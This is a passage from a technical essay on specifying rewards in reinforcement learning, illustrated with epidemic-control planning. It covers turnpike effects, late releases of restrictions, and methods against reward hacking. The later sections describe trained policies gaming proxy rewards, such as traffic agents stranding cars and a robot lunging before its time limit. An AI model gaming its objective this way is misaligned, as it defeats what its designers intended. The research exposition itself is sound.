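$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\mid\pi),\qquad V_i^{\pi}=\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,R_i(s,a).$$

The second equation expresses every total as a weighted sum of these visit frequencies, so no Markov reward can separate an acceptable policy from an unacceptable one if their visit frequencies are identical. This happens when the two policies differ only in a situation that neither reaches, such as a level of infection that never occurs in the simulation. Miura calls a task consistent, or non-degenerate, if it contains no such pair.

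For every consistent task whose policies are deterministic, meaning they never choose actions at random, some set of rewards and minimums accepts exactly the acceptable policies. The set needs no more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

The proof is geometric. The visit frequencies of all policies form a convex shape, with each deterministic policy at a corner. No mixture of the acceptable policies can reach an unacceptable policy's corner, so a flat cut can remove that policy without removing any acceptable one. Requiring a minimum total reward makes such a cut, and one cut for each unacceptable policy is always enough.

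The result can fail when policies are random. Suppose the planner accepts "always tight" and "always loose" but rejects tossing a coin each week to choose between them. Each total for the coin-toss policy is the average of the corresponding totals for the two acceptable policies. If both acceptable policies reach a minimum, the coin-toss policy does too, so adding more rewards cannot exclude it.

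Plans A and B are deterministic, and the planner could separate them with one extra objective that allows at most 30 admissions in week six. Plan A has 10 that week and plan B has 60. But plan C, with levels 4, 3, 0, 0, 1, 4 and admissions 60, 35, 15, 25, 50, 25, also totals 12 and 210, and it meets the new limit. Under plan C, restrictions are lifted in week three, admissions more than triple by week five, and another lockdown is needed in week six. To exclude plan C, the planner has to realise that such plans exist, and then either add another objective or replace the week-six limit with a better one.

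More objectives can therefore close the gap in principle, but whoever chooses them must first know which policies are acceptable. The planner doesn't need a complete list, because one well-chosen reward can exclude many bad policies. It may be enough to know why a policy is unacceptable, which requires either foreseeing the failure or looking at a trajectory in which it happens.

A problem with 100 states and five actions has 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 70 digits. Miura's guarantee allows up to one reward for each unacceptable policy, so the list of rewards could be unmanageably long. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and identifies a much shorter list that always works. It has one reward for every combination of state, action and next state,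 so two policies have the same totals only if they produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. This problem would still need 50,000 rewards, and Subramani and colleagues doubt that so many are practical. A planner would also need a utility function over all 50,000 totals, because the totals describe a policy's behaviour in detail without showing whether it is desirable.

Two policies can also have very different visit frequencies and still get the same score. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives Lipschitz constants for objectives that depend on visit frequencies. When the objective is the lowest of several totals, the constant *L* is the largest absolute score that any of them can give in one step. *L* limits how much the objective can differ between two policies for a given distance between their visit frequencies, but the objective can still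 be equal for both. Plans A and B choose different restriction levels every week, so their visit frequencies do not overlap, yet they tie.

In principle, a single total can encode a whole trajectory. With a discount factor of 0.1, the restriction levels become the digits of a decimal number, so plan A totals 3.32211 and plan B totals 4.44. Subramani and colleagues use a construction of this type to prove that a sufficiently arbitrary function of the return can express any scoring of trajectories. This does not contradict the tie result, because the plans no longer have equal returns. The construction is useless to a planner who has not already judged the trajectories, because the function has to assign each total the score of its trajectory.

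### Adding history to the state

If the state included some of the past, an ordinary reward could score timing directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. An ordinary reward can't score this if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but it can if the state also records whether a request is outstanding.

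The epidemic planner can do the same by adding last week's admissions to the state. A third objective could then penalise every rise in admissions while restrictions are below level 2. Plan A scores 0, while Plan B scores 50, for rises of 10 in week five and 40 in week six. Plan C scores 35, so this objective penalises it too. The alternating-weeks task becomes just as easy once the state includes last week's limit, because the reward can then be 1 for every change.

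*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes someone who values both play and work but discounts future play much more steeply. Playing today and working ever after is worth 3.20, working from today is worth 3.00 and playing for ever is worth 1.00, so the best plan is to play for exactly one day. But if the person repeats the calculation each day, one more day of play always looks best, and they end up playing for ever, the worst of the three plans. Pitis proves that, under some standard assumptions about rational choice, no Markov reward can combine objectives whose discount factors differ in this way. Adding one parameter per objective to the state provides enough memory to remove the problem.

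How far this can go is part of the debate over the reward hypothesis, the claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that if a planner's preferences over histories satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, a suitable reward always exists. Each week's reward is the change in the utility of the history so far:

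$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

Here *h* is the history and *t* is the new step. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so they can rank plan A above plan B, but calculating them generally requires a complete memory of the past. A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom about how preferences change when something happens first, and the alternating-weeks task violates that axiom. The result also assumes a planner who can already rank histories, a judgement that was missing from the totals.

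A complete memory has to distinguish a very large number of histories. Five restriction levels over 17 weeks, the length of the Belgian simulation, allow about 763 billion sequences, even before counting what happens in the epidemic. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. A planner therefore has to choose a few features of the past to keep, which again requires some idea of what could go wrong.

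Many methods give the policy a memory by adding the rewards received so far to the state, so that it can act on which objective has fallen behind. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that such a policy needs those rewards for as long as it runs, even after it has stopped learning. With an ordinary policy, operators can remove the equipment that measures rewards once training is over.

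In their example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the policy then chooses which objective gets the next 4. The utility is the lower of the two totals. If the policy is given the actual first reward, it always reaches (4, 4), for a utility of 4. If it is given only an estimate of the average reward, (2, 2), it chooses wrongly half the time and its utility averages 2. A safer route that always gives (3, 3) would then be better, but a policy trained with the true rewards has learned not to take it.

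Vamplew and Foale recommend training with the estimates from the start if the true rewards will not be available later. This would probably matter for an epidemic policy, because hospitals can count admissions every week but a government would have to estimate how many social contacts people had lost.

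## Harm that falls after the simulation ends

A return also leaves out everything that happens after the last step of the simulation. If the harm from an action takes weeks to appear, training gives a policy little or no penalty for taking that action near the end. Reopening too early can then be the best plan as measured by the return, which is most likely why some of the Belgian policies did it.

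### The arithmetic of an early release

Suppose that lifting restrictions causes 2,000 extra infections in the first week, and that this number doubles each week. As in the earlier example of a late wave, 2% of infected people go to hospital two weeks after catching the virus. If a policy lifts restrictions three weeks before scoring stops, it causes 14,000 extra infections in that time. These lead to 280 hospital admissions, only 40 of which happen before scoring stops.

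The table compares releases of different lengths to show how this changes the best plan for a planner who thinks a week without restrictions is worth 100 admissions. The net benefit is the value of those weeks minus the admissions.

| Weeks without restrictions before the end | Admissions before the end | Net benefit | All admissions from infections before the end | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
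| 1 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 260 | 280 | 20 |
| 4 | 120 | 280 | 600 | −200 |
| 5 | 280 | 220 | 1,240 | −740 |

If the score includes only admissions before the simulation ends, the best plan lifts restrictions four weeks before the end, or two weeks before if the score also includes infections and counts every fifty as one admission. Restrictions in the last two weeks cannot prevent any admission included in the score, so a policy trained on admissions should lift restrictions for those weeks however little the planner values social contact. A better training algorithm would only make the policy more likely to lift restrictions four weeks early.

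Counting infections removes the delay but still leaves out people who catch the virus after the scoring stops. If infections keep doubling after the three-week release, 16,000 people will catch the virus in the next week, more than in the three scored weeks combined.

### Turnpikes and leaving arcs

This behaviour is well known in optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best sequence of actions in a system with known equations. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) explain in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* that the best solutions to many long problems approach a particular steady state, stay close to it most of the time and may move away from it near the end.

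The steady state is the "turnpike", an American word for a toll motorway. The economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow introduced the term in a 1958 book on linear programming in economics. They compared long-run economic growth to a long drive, on which taking the motorway is faster even if it adds some distance at either end. The three stages of such a solution are the entry arc, the turnpike arc and the leaving arc.

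More precisely, a problem has the turnpike property if the time that its best solutions spend away from the steady state has an upper limit that does not depend on the horizon. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a stronger result for linear systems with quadratic costs:

$$\lVert x(t)-\bar x\rVert+\lVert u(t)-\bar u\rVert\le C\left(\lVert x_0-\bar x\rVert+\lVert x_1-\bar x\rVert\right)\left(e^{-\nu t}+e^{-\nu(T-t)}\right).$$

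*x* is the state, *u* is the action, and the bars mark their values on the turnpike. The problem fixes the starting state $x_0$ and the final state $x_1$, and *T* is the horizon. The left side measures how far the best solution is from the turnpike at time *t*. The first exponential shrinks with time from the start, and the second grows as the end approaches. If ν is 0.5 per week, the first is below 0.01 ten weeks after the start, as is the second ten weeks before the end. *C* and ν do not depend on *T*, so a longer horizon lengthens the middle stretch but does not reduce the departure at the end. For nonlinear systems, Trélat and Zuazua give a version that holds near the turnpike.

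Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate the three arcs with a fishery. The manager chooses a fishing rate *u* between 0 and 5, and *x* is the density of fish:

$$\min_u\int_0^T\left(x+2u-2xu\right)dt,\qquad \dot x=x\,(5-x-u).$$

The term 2*xu* is the value of the catch, 2*u* is the cost of fishing, and *x* adds a small charge for the stock. On the turnpike, the density is 2.75 and the fishing rate is 2.25, which exactly offsets the stock's natural growth.

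Fish left in the water at time *T* have no value in this score, so the best fishing rate jumps to its maximum of 5 near the end. Solving the equations shows that the density then falls from 2.75 to about 1.68, a loss of almost two-fifths, in the last 0.23 units of time. This policy is optimal for the stated objective, but it leaves a depleted stock for whoever manages the fishery next.

### A hundred weeks in Germany

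*Robust and optimal predictive control of the COVID-19 outbreak* (Köhler, Schwenkel and colleagues, 2020) reports a release of this kind in an epidemic model fitted to German data. Restrictions range from 0 (none) to 1 (the lockdown of mid-April 2020) and can change once a week for 100 weeks from 21 April 2020. The researchers assumed that a vaccine would be available after those 100 weeks.

They first simulated two simple rules for easing the lockdown gradually. The cautious rule allows a small step when new infections are falling and fewer than 40% of intensive care beds are occupied, and tightens restrictions again when occupancy rises above 70%. The second rule uses limits of 60% and 85%, and leads to more patients than the intensive care units can hold. They then used an optimiser to search for the weekly restrictions that would minimise deaths at no greater total social cost than each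 rule.

The optimised policies reduced deaths to 26% of the number under the cautious rule and 39% of that under the second rule. Both policies first contain the outbreak and then relax restrictions slowly. At the end they relax them much more, and infections are rising when the simulation stops.

Köhler and colleagues identify this as turnpike behaviour and call the final release the leaving arc. The comparison is somewhat loose because restrictions ease gradually in the middle of the period instead of settling at a constant level. The cause, given in the table above, is that most consequences of the last decisions come after week 100. The researchers advise against the release if the vaccine is not ready, because infections could then grow out of control.

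The optimiser worked directly from the equations and used the exact state of the epidemic. It involved no learning, so poor training cannot explain the release.

In another case from the same study, the virus spread faster than the planning model assumed, and two policies with the same social cost had similar numbers of deaths at week 100. But one of them left so many people critically ill at that point that deaths would have kept rising significantly, even with a vaccine.

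### Counting deaths that are already inevitable

One remedy is a terminal cost, an amount added to the score for the state in which the simulation ends. Köhler and colleagues include one. Their optimiser minimises *F*, the deaths so far plus the deaths to expect among people already infected:

$$F=E+p_3\left(T+p_2\left(A+R+p_1\,(I+D)\right)\right).$$

*E* is the number of people who have died, *I* and *D* are the numbers of infected people without symptoms, *A* and *R* are the numbers with symptoms, and *T* is now the number with life-threatening symptoms. Each *p* is the probability of getting worse instead of recovering. With the researchers' fitted values, 57% of infected people without symptoms develop them ($p_1$), 19% of people with symptoms become critically ill ($p_2$), and 30% of the critically ill die ($p_3$).

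Their estimates for Germany on 21 April 2020 were 4,810 deaths, 20,581 infected people without symptoms, 49,972 with symptoms and 11,469 in a life-threatening condition. The formula gives about 7,000 further deaths among the infected, so a simulation that stopped that day and counted only past deaths would have missed more than half of the total.

In the example with the table, a terminal cost of this kind would add the admissions that occur after the simulation ends but result from infections before the end. The best release would then move from four weeks early to two weeks early.

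But the German optimiser still chose a large release with this terminal cost. The formula counts people infected by week 100 but not anyone they infect afterwards. That would be correct if a vaccine stopped all transmission on the day the simulation ended. If the vaccine came three months late, or reached people gradually, the formula would miss most of the harm from the release. It also assumes that intensive care units do not overflow after week 100.

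### Limiting the final state

The planner can instead impose a terminal constraint, a condition that the final state has to meet. In an appendix, Köhler and colleagues require that each category of infected people be no larger at week 100 than under the simple rule. This prevented the late release but led to what they call a "slight increase" in deaths, for which they give no figure.

Deaths increase because the social budget stays the same. Restrictions that the optimiser has to keep for the final weeks cannot be used earlier, when they would have prevented deaths that count towards the score. The score does not include infections that the constraint prevents after week 100, so the comparison makes the constraint look more harmful than it is, unless the vaccine arrives on time.

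This remedy assumes that the simple rule leaves the country in an acceptable state. If the simulation ended mid-wave under that rule, the constraint would allow the optimised policy to end mid-wave too. A planner could instead choose a fixed limit, such as 5,000 infected people, but would then have to judge what the health service could manage afterwards.

A second appendix requires that the cumulative social cost in every week not exceed the simple rule's cumulative cost up to that week. A policy that uses its whole budget must therefore incur at least as much social cost as the rule over the final weeks, so it cannot offset strict early measures with a late release. Under this limit, the optimiser reduced deaths by only 33% and 37%, compared with 74% and 61% without it. Much of the original gain evidently came from using more of the budget early.

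### Longer and moving horizons

Simulating for longer mostly postpones the problem if nothing else changes. Bayón (2023), in *Entry and leaving arcs of turnpikes*, points out that when the final state is free, the leaving arc ends at the same value regardless of the starting state and the horizon. In the fishery, the density ends at 1.68 whether the manager plans for two units of time or two hundred.

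A longer horizon helps if the planner discards the end of the plan. For example, someone who needs a policy for 100 weeks could optimise over 150 and use only the first 100. The plan then depends on the model's forecasts for another 50 weeks, and errors in epidemic models grow quickly. If infections multiply by 1.9 a week and the model uses 2, its forecast after 20 weeks is almost three times the true number.

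Re-planning can also help, depending on whether the final date moves. Köhler and colleagues recalculate their policy every week from the latest measurements but keep the same final date, so the plan covers ten weeks at week 90 and one week at week 99. This corrects for errors in the model but doesn't change when the release happens.

With a moving horizon, the planner looks the same number of weeks ahead each time it plans. Suppose it looks ten weeks ahead every week, and the best plan always lifts restrictions for the last four, as in the table. The planner carries out only the first week before making a new ten-week plan, which again starts with six weeks of restrictions, so the planned release never happens. According to Trélat and Zuazua, researchers have used the turnpike property to prove that moving-horizon planning converges.

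The planning window has to be longer than the leaving arc, the final part of the plan in which restrictions are released. With a four-week window, the release would start in the plan's first week, so the planner would carry it out immediately. A moving horizon also never ends restrictions by itself. Each new plan begins with another week of restrictions until immunity or a vaccine changes the calculation, so the approach implicitly relies on the public tolerating them for as long as necessary.

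### Time limits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, programmers often set the horizon only for convenience, stopping each run after a fixed number of steps and restarting the simulator so that the agent experiences more varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) separates tasks that really end at the time limit from tasks that continue after it.

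The simplest example has two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit, and every step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, for a return of 1. If the run continued for another ten steps, the return would be −9.

Deadlines can also make risks worthwhile. In another example, a driver stuck behind a slow queue has to reach an exit. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of causing a crash. A driver one place from the exit should wait if there is plenty of time left, but overtake if only one step remains.

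The researchers saw something similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. When the agent received the remaining time as input, it learned to leap forward just before the 300-step limit, which the researchers call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

Agents without this information did not learn the leap. The Belgian network receives the number of weeks left as an input, so it could time a release in the same way. Removing this input would be a poor remedy because the same situation would then seem to have different returns for no visible reason, which makes training less stable. The agent could also still get clues about the time from the rest of the state, such as the number of people already infected in an epidemic.

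For tasks that continue, Pardo and colleagues change how the agent learns from the last step. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The estimate for a state moves towards a target *y*:

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended,}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out.}\end{cases}$$

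Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s′* is the next state and $\hat v(s')$ is its estimated value. A common mistake is to use the first line when time runs out, which treats all later reward as zero. With the second line, a state in which the robot is about to fall gets a low value even if the fall comes after the time limit. Hopper agents trained this way on runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

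In effect, the agent learns a terminal cost from experience, so nobody has to write a formula for it. The method assumes that the world works the same way after the time limit as before, and that the agent has seen enough similar states to estimate their value. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states. Even with varied starting states, training an epidemic policy only on spring and summer would leave out the effects of schools reopening in the autumn.

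### Scoring the whole epidemic

Even if restrictions must end by a certain date, a policy's score can include infections that occur afterwards. *Optimal control of an SIR epidemic through finite-time non-pharmaceutical intervention* (Ketcheson, 2021) allows restrictions only up to a time *T* but counts everyone who ever catches the virus. It uses the simplest standard model, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered, and assumes that no vaccine arrives.

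No endless simulation is necessary, because a formula gives the final outcome from the state at time *T*:

$$x_\infty=x_T\,e^{-\sigma_0\left(x_T+y_T-x_\infty\right)}.$$

Here $x_T$ and $y_T$ are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected when restrictions end, and $x_\infty$ is the share that never catches the virus. The reproduction number $\sigma_0$ is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune or under restrictions. With $\sigma_0=3$, infections decline without restrictions once two-thirds of the population is immune, a threshold called herd immunity.

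Two hypothetical countries both lift restrictions when 1% of the population is infected, with 60% of people still susceptible in the first and 35% in the second. A score that counts infections only up to that date ranks the first country higher, because 40% of its people have caught the virus, compared with 65% in the second. But by the formula, another 45% of the first country's population will catch it later, compared with 9% in the second. This reverses the ranking, with final totals of 85% and 74%.

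According to Ketcheson, scoring the long-term outcome "drastically changes" the best policy. If restrictions carry no penalty, the best plan is to do nothing at first and then apply the strictest measures until the last day. For a disease with an infectious period of about ten days and a final stretch of 30 days, the measures should start when 35% of people are still susceptible. The German plan does the reverse and ends by lifting restrictions.

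Such a plan would overwhelm hospitals before restrictions began, so Ketcheson also adds penalties for restrictions and for exceeding hospital capacity. With a high penalty for exceeding capacity, restrictions start in time to protect hospitals and end before time *T*, but with a lower one they continue to the last day. Ending restrictions early can therefore be optimal even when the score includes everything that happens afterward.

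The assumption about vaccines matters as much here as it did in Germany. If a vaccine arrived soon after time *T*, the first country in the example would have made the better choice, because it would still have 60% of its people to protect.

Kantner and Koprucki (2020), in *Beyond just "flattening the curve"*, also use a model fitted to the German outbreak, but unlike Köhler and colleagues, they assume that nobody ever finds a vaccine. Their terminal cost pushes the susceptible share to just below the herd immunity threshold, and their horizon is long enough that extending it hardly changes the result. The best policy starts with a strict lockdown, then keeps the number of cases roughly constant for a long period and finally tightens restrictions moderately. The two models differ in other ways, but the vaccine assumption is probably the main reason their policy tightens at the end and Köhler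 and colleagues' relaxes.

Evain and Loeb (2023), in *Geometric approach for non pharmaceutical interventions in epidemiology*, attribute earlier studies' disagreement about strong early measures to when outcomes were scored. Studies that counted deaths at a fixed date found these measures effective, while studies that looked at the longer term did not. Evain and Loeb compare such measures to a free loan, which helps in the short term but has no lasting benefit once repaid. In one of their simulations, four weeks of moderate restrictions led to fewer infections in the long run than six weeks of stricter ones because they were better timed.

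### When late relaxation is right

A release near the end can be sensible if the modellers' assumption about the future is true. The German release would be a good plan if a vaccine stopped transmission at week 100, because restrictions in the last weeks would then be a heavy burden and prevent few deaths.

Relaxing restrictions is also right once a population has herd immunity. Köhler and colleagues calculate that Germany would have needed more than six years to reach it without overloading intensive care, so a 100-week plan could not rely on it.

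The virus may also have almost disappeared, but in the same model it takes 305 days of lockdown to bring the expected number of active cases below one half. Even then, a single case from abroad could start a new outbreak. The researchers also simulated lifting all restrictions immediately, after 50 days and after 150 days, and each led to a wave of almost the same height. If the simulation had stopped on day 150, the longest lockdown would have looked like a complete success.

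Sometimes a new wave is an acceptable part of the plan. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) look for the intervention of limited length that minimises the largest number of people infected at one time. For a disease like COVID-19, the best 28-day intervention lowers this peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. It always ends before herd immunity, and infections then rise to a second peak as high as the first. The researchers argue that policymakers acted too late if there is no second peak.

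Rising infections after a release therefore do not by themselves show that a policy is bad. In this model the second peak is part of the score, so the optimisation balances it against the first, whereas the German score left out infections after week 100. But Morris and colleagues' plan depends on precise timing. If the intervention starts one week late, the peak is barely lower than with no intervention.

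## Concerns that the objectives omit or measure badly

A longer horizon does not help with a harm that no objective measures at any step. Training does not discourage such a harm and often encourages it, because protecting something outside the score can use resources that would improve the score.

### How harm moves to where nobody measures it

Suppose a hospital has 100 nurses to divide between COVID-19 wards and cancer screening, and that *n* nurses on the wards prevent 20√*n* deaths. If the score counts only COVID-19 deaths, the best policy puts all 100 nurses on the wards. This prevents 200 deaths, compared with 180 if 19 nurses stay in screening, but it closes the screening clinic. It would still be the best policy under that score if moving those 19 nurses to the wards prevented only one more death.

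In this example, no objective covers cancer. The hospital could add one by counting the people it screens, as a stand-in for the cancers it catches early. Suppose screening a high-risk person takes half an hour and finds cancer 1% of the time, while screening a low-risk person takes ten minutes and finds it 0.1% of the time. A policy that maximises the count would screen six low-risk people an hour instead of two high-risk people, which triples the count but cuts the number of cancers found by 70%. Maximising the count changed the mix of patients, so the count was no longer a good guide to the number of cancers found.

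Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the written reward, or proxy, but badly on the true reward, which is what the designer wanted. The term can obscure an important difference between measuring an objective badly and omitting one. The screening policy raises its score through a kind of screening that nobody wanted, so the hospital needs a better measure of screening. The count of COVID-19 deaths is accurate, and a director who sincerely asked for the fewest such deaths got that result. The director may realise only on seeing the closed clinic that the request was incomplete, and then has to decide what else matters.

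The Belgian case is closer to the director's. The low admissions were real, and a planner could have asked for them in good faith.

### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of the problem. They used four simulated settings: motorway traffic with some self-driving cars, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They designated one or more true rewards in each setting and wrote nine faulty versions in total. They trained policies on the faulty rewards and scored those policies on the true ones.

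They distinguish three kinds of fault:

- Misweighting means that the reward includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- An ontological fault means that the reward uses different quantities to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time as a measure of congestion.
- A scope fault means that the reward covers only part of the relevant area or period. For example, a city that monitors only its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

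Scoring an epidemic only until 31 August is a scope fault because it ignores what happens afterwards. The ontological group is broader than its definition suggests, because it also includes a reward that omits political cost.

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes to see what happens as policies become more capable. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

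| Setting | Fault in the reward | Kind | Does the true reward fall as networks grow? | Is there a sharp change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for lane changes | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed replaces commuting time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
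| COVID-19 | too small a penalty for harm to health | misweighting | no | no |
| COVID-19 | ignores political cost | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | ontological | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk replaces cost | ontological | yes | no |

Five of the nine rewards led to misalignment, meaning that the true reward fell. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, and the policy typically switched to a different kind of behaviour at that point.

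In one traffic task, small networks learned to merge a self-driving car from the slip road, which slightly slows the cars already on the motorway. Larger networks left the car stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the motorway cars far outnumbered those trying to join, but average commuting time also rose because some people never got onto the motorway. An engineer who saw a small network behave sensibly would have had little warning of what a larger one would do with the same reward.

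Finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward of traffic policies, while their proxy score stayed about the same. In Riverraid, training larger networks on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm, but training longer on it eventually lowered the true reward.

The proxies looked reasonable because, in most cases, their scores had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even for fully trained policies.

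### Strict rules before the public sees an epidemic

The epidemic simulator uses population and infection data from Austin, Texas. It has five stages of restrictions, and each day the policy can raise, lower or keep the current stage. The policy receives test results but not the true number of infections. The proxy reward combines infections with the severity of the restrictions, and the true reward also includes a political cost.

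When trained on the proxy in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the larger network raised restrictions much sooner than the smaller one. Acting early kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low, but it also meant imposing strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness, which the researchers warn could provoke unrest. More testing, which gives the policy better information about the epidemic, left the proxy score about the same and slightly lowered the true reward.

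A planner who saw only the averages for intensive care and restrictions would probably think this policy excellent. But it imposes restrictions before people can see why they are needed, which is nearly the opposite of the Belgian policy's fault of lifting them before it is safe.

A health minister might defend the policy, because acting before hospitals fill up can save lives and shorten a lockdown. The policy is bad only if acting early is as politically damaging as the true reward assumes. The experiment is good evidence that a policy will sacrifice a concern that no objective covers, but it doesn't show how much that concern should count.

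### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that explains how a reasonable proxy can fail. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or the measures that governments actually used in the pandemic. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

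Average speed is a correlated proxy for commuting time because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road. The correlation need not hold in situations that the base policy never reaches, and training can lead the new policy into them.

Their remedy is to penalise the new policy for moving away from the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \tilde V^{\pi}-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2\left(\rho^{\pi}\,\Vert\,\rho^{\text{base}}\right)},\qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

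$\tilde V^{\pi}$ is the policy's return on the proxy, and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. ρ is the visit frequencies introduced earlier, rescaled to sum to 1, and the return is on the same scale. The penalty needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is about 0.44 when *r* is 0.9 and 0.87 when *r* is 0.5.

The χ² term measures how much the two policies' visit frequencies differ, and it is especially large when the new policy often visits situations that the base policy rarely does. The term's square root is about 0.90 when the share of time spent in a situation rises from 1% to 10%, but only 0.18 when it rises from 50% to 59%.

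Comparing visit frequencies also detects harm that builds up gradually. In the insulin setting, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can push blood glucose far outside the healthy range, even though every action looks normal. A penalty on differences between individual actions largely misses this.

The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, using the best version of the visit-frequency penalty in each setting. Higher rewards, which here are those closer to zero, are better.

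| Setting | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy, staying close | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |

The remedy prevented reward hacking in all three settings. In the pandemic setting, however, it closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with more than four-fifths in the other two. The pandemic proxy omits political cost, but a policy that stays close to what governments did inherits some of their caution about that cost. It also inherits their mistakes, which may be why the improvement was small.

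These are also best-case figures, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose which penalty strength to report. A real planner would not have the true reward, and the choice of strength matters. In the pandemic case, halving the strength of one version of the penalty changed the result from −11.17 to −27.16.

Two studies of insulin control made opposite choices about which reward was the true one. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who cannot afford expensive treatment, so they treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the faulty one. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and found that the larger network's safer treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true reward and used a proxy that favoured low cost. Someone could sincerely prefer either objective, so a patient and a doctor could disagree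 about which policy was hacking its reward.

### Repairing the reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, change the reward itself, using the same traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and a small gardening task. Their method trains a policy on the proxy, pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and asks which trajectory in each pair is better. It then learns a correction *g* to the reward for each step:

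$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

The process repeats with the corrected reward. The method is designed to fix wrongly ranked pairs mainly by lowering the reward for the worse trajectory rather than raising it for the better one, and to leave rewards unchanged for pairs the proxy ranked correctly. This works well when the proxy is mostly sound but overvalues a few actions.

The repaired policies beat the reference policy in every setting. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired pandemic reward were close to the best achievable, even though the same reference policy had limited the penalty method. In the insulin setting, however, performance eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward continued much longer than it had during the repair.

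A simulated judge made the comparisons using the hidden true reward, with some random error. Each round of repair in the pandemic task used 6,241 comparisons drawn from 158 trajectories. At one comparison a minute, a human expert would need 13 eight-hour days to complete a single round. The expert would also have to notice the political cost of a lockdown from what the trajectory shows, whereas the simulated judge's formula already included it.

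Collecting comparisons without a proxy also caused problems. In the gardening task, a robot should water every tomato plant. After 1,800 comparisons, the standard method had learned a new proxy for watering, the number of visits to tomatoes, so its policy stayed beside one plant.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward with a given correlation to the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible on the one that gives it the lowest return. They do not try to find the true reward. Across five environments, this gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

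One method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and finds the weights under which the policy performs worst. This could help a planner see where the policy is vulnerable, but it won't reveal political consequences if nobody has listed them as a feature.

### Fairness between groups

Planners can easily omit fairness because a total doesn't show who bears the harm. For example, 210 admissions could be split across three equally large groups as 70, 70 and 70, or as 30, 50 and 130. The Belgian reward adds up admissions across ten age groups, so it would also treat different splits of the same total as equal.

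Jia, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fair Policies for Infectious Diseases Mitigation using Path Integral Control*, simulate an epidemic in upper-, middle- and lower-income regions. The policy sets vaccination and lockdown levels in each region over 180 days. The method calculates actions from 1,000 simulated epidemics at each step instead of learning by trial and error, but its designers must still choose what to score.

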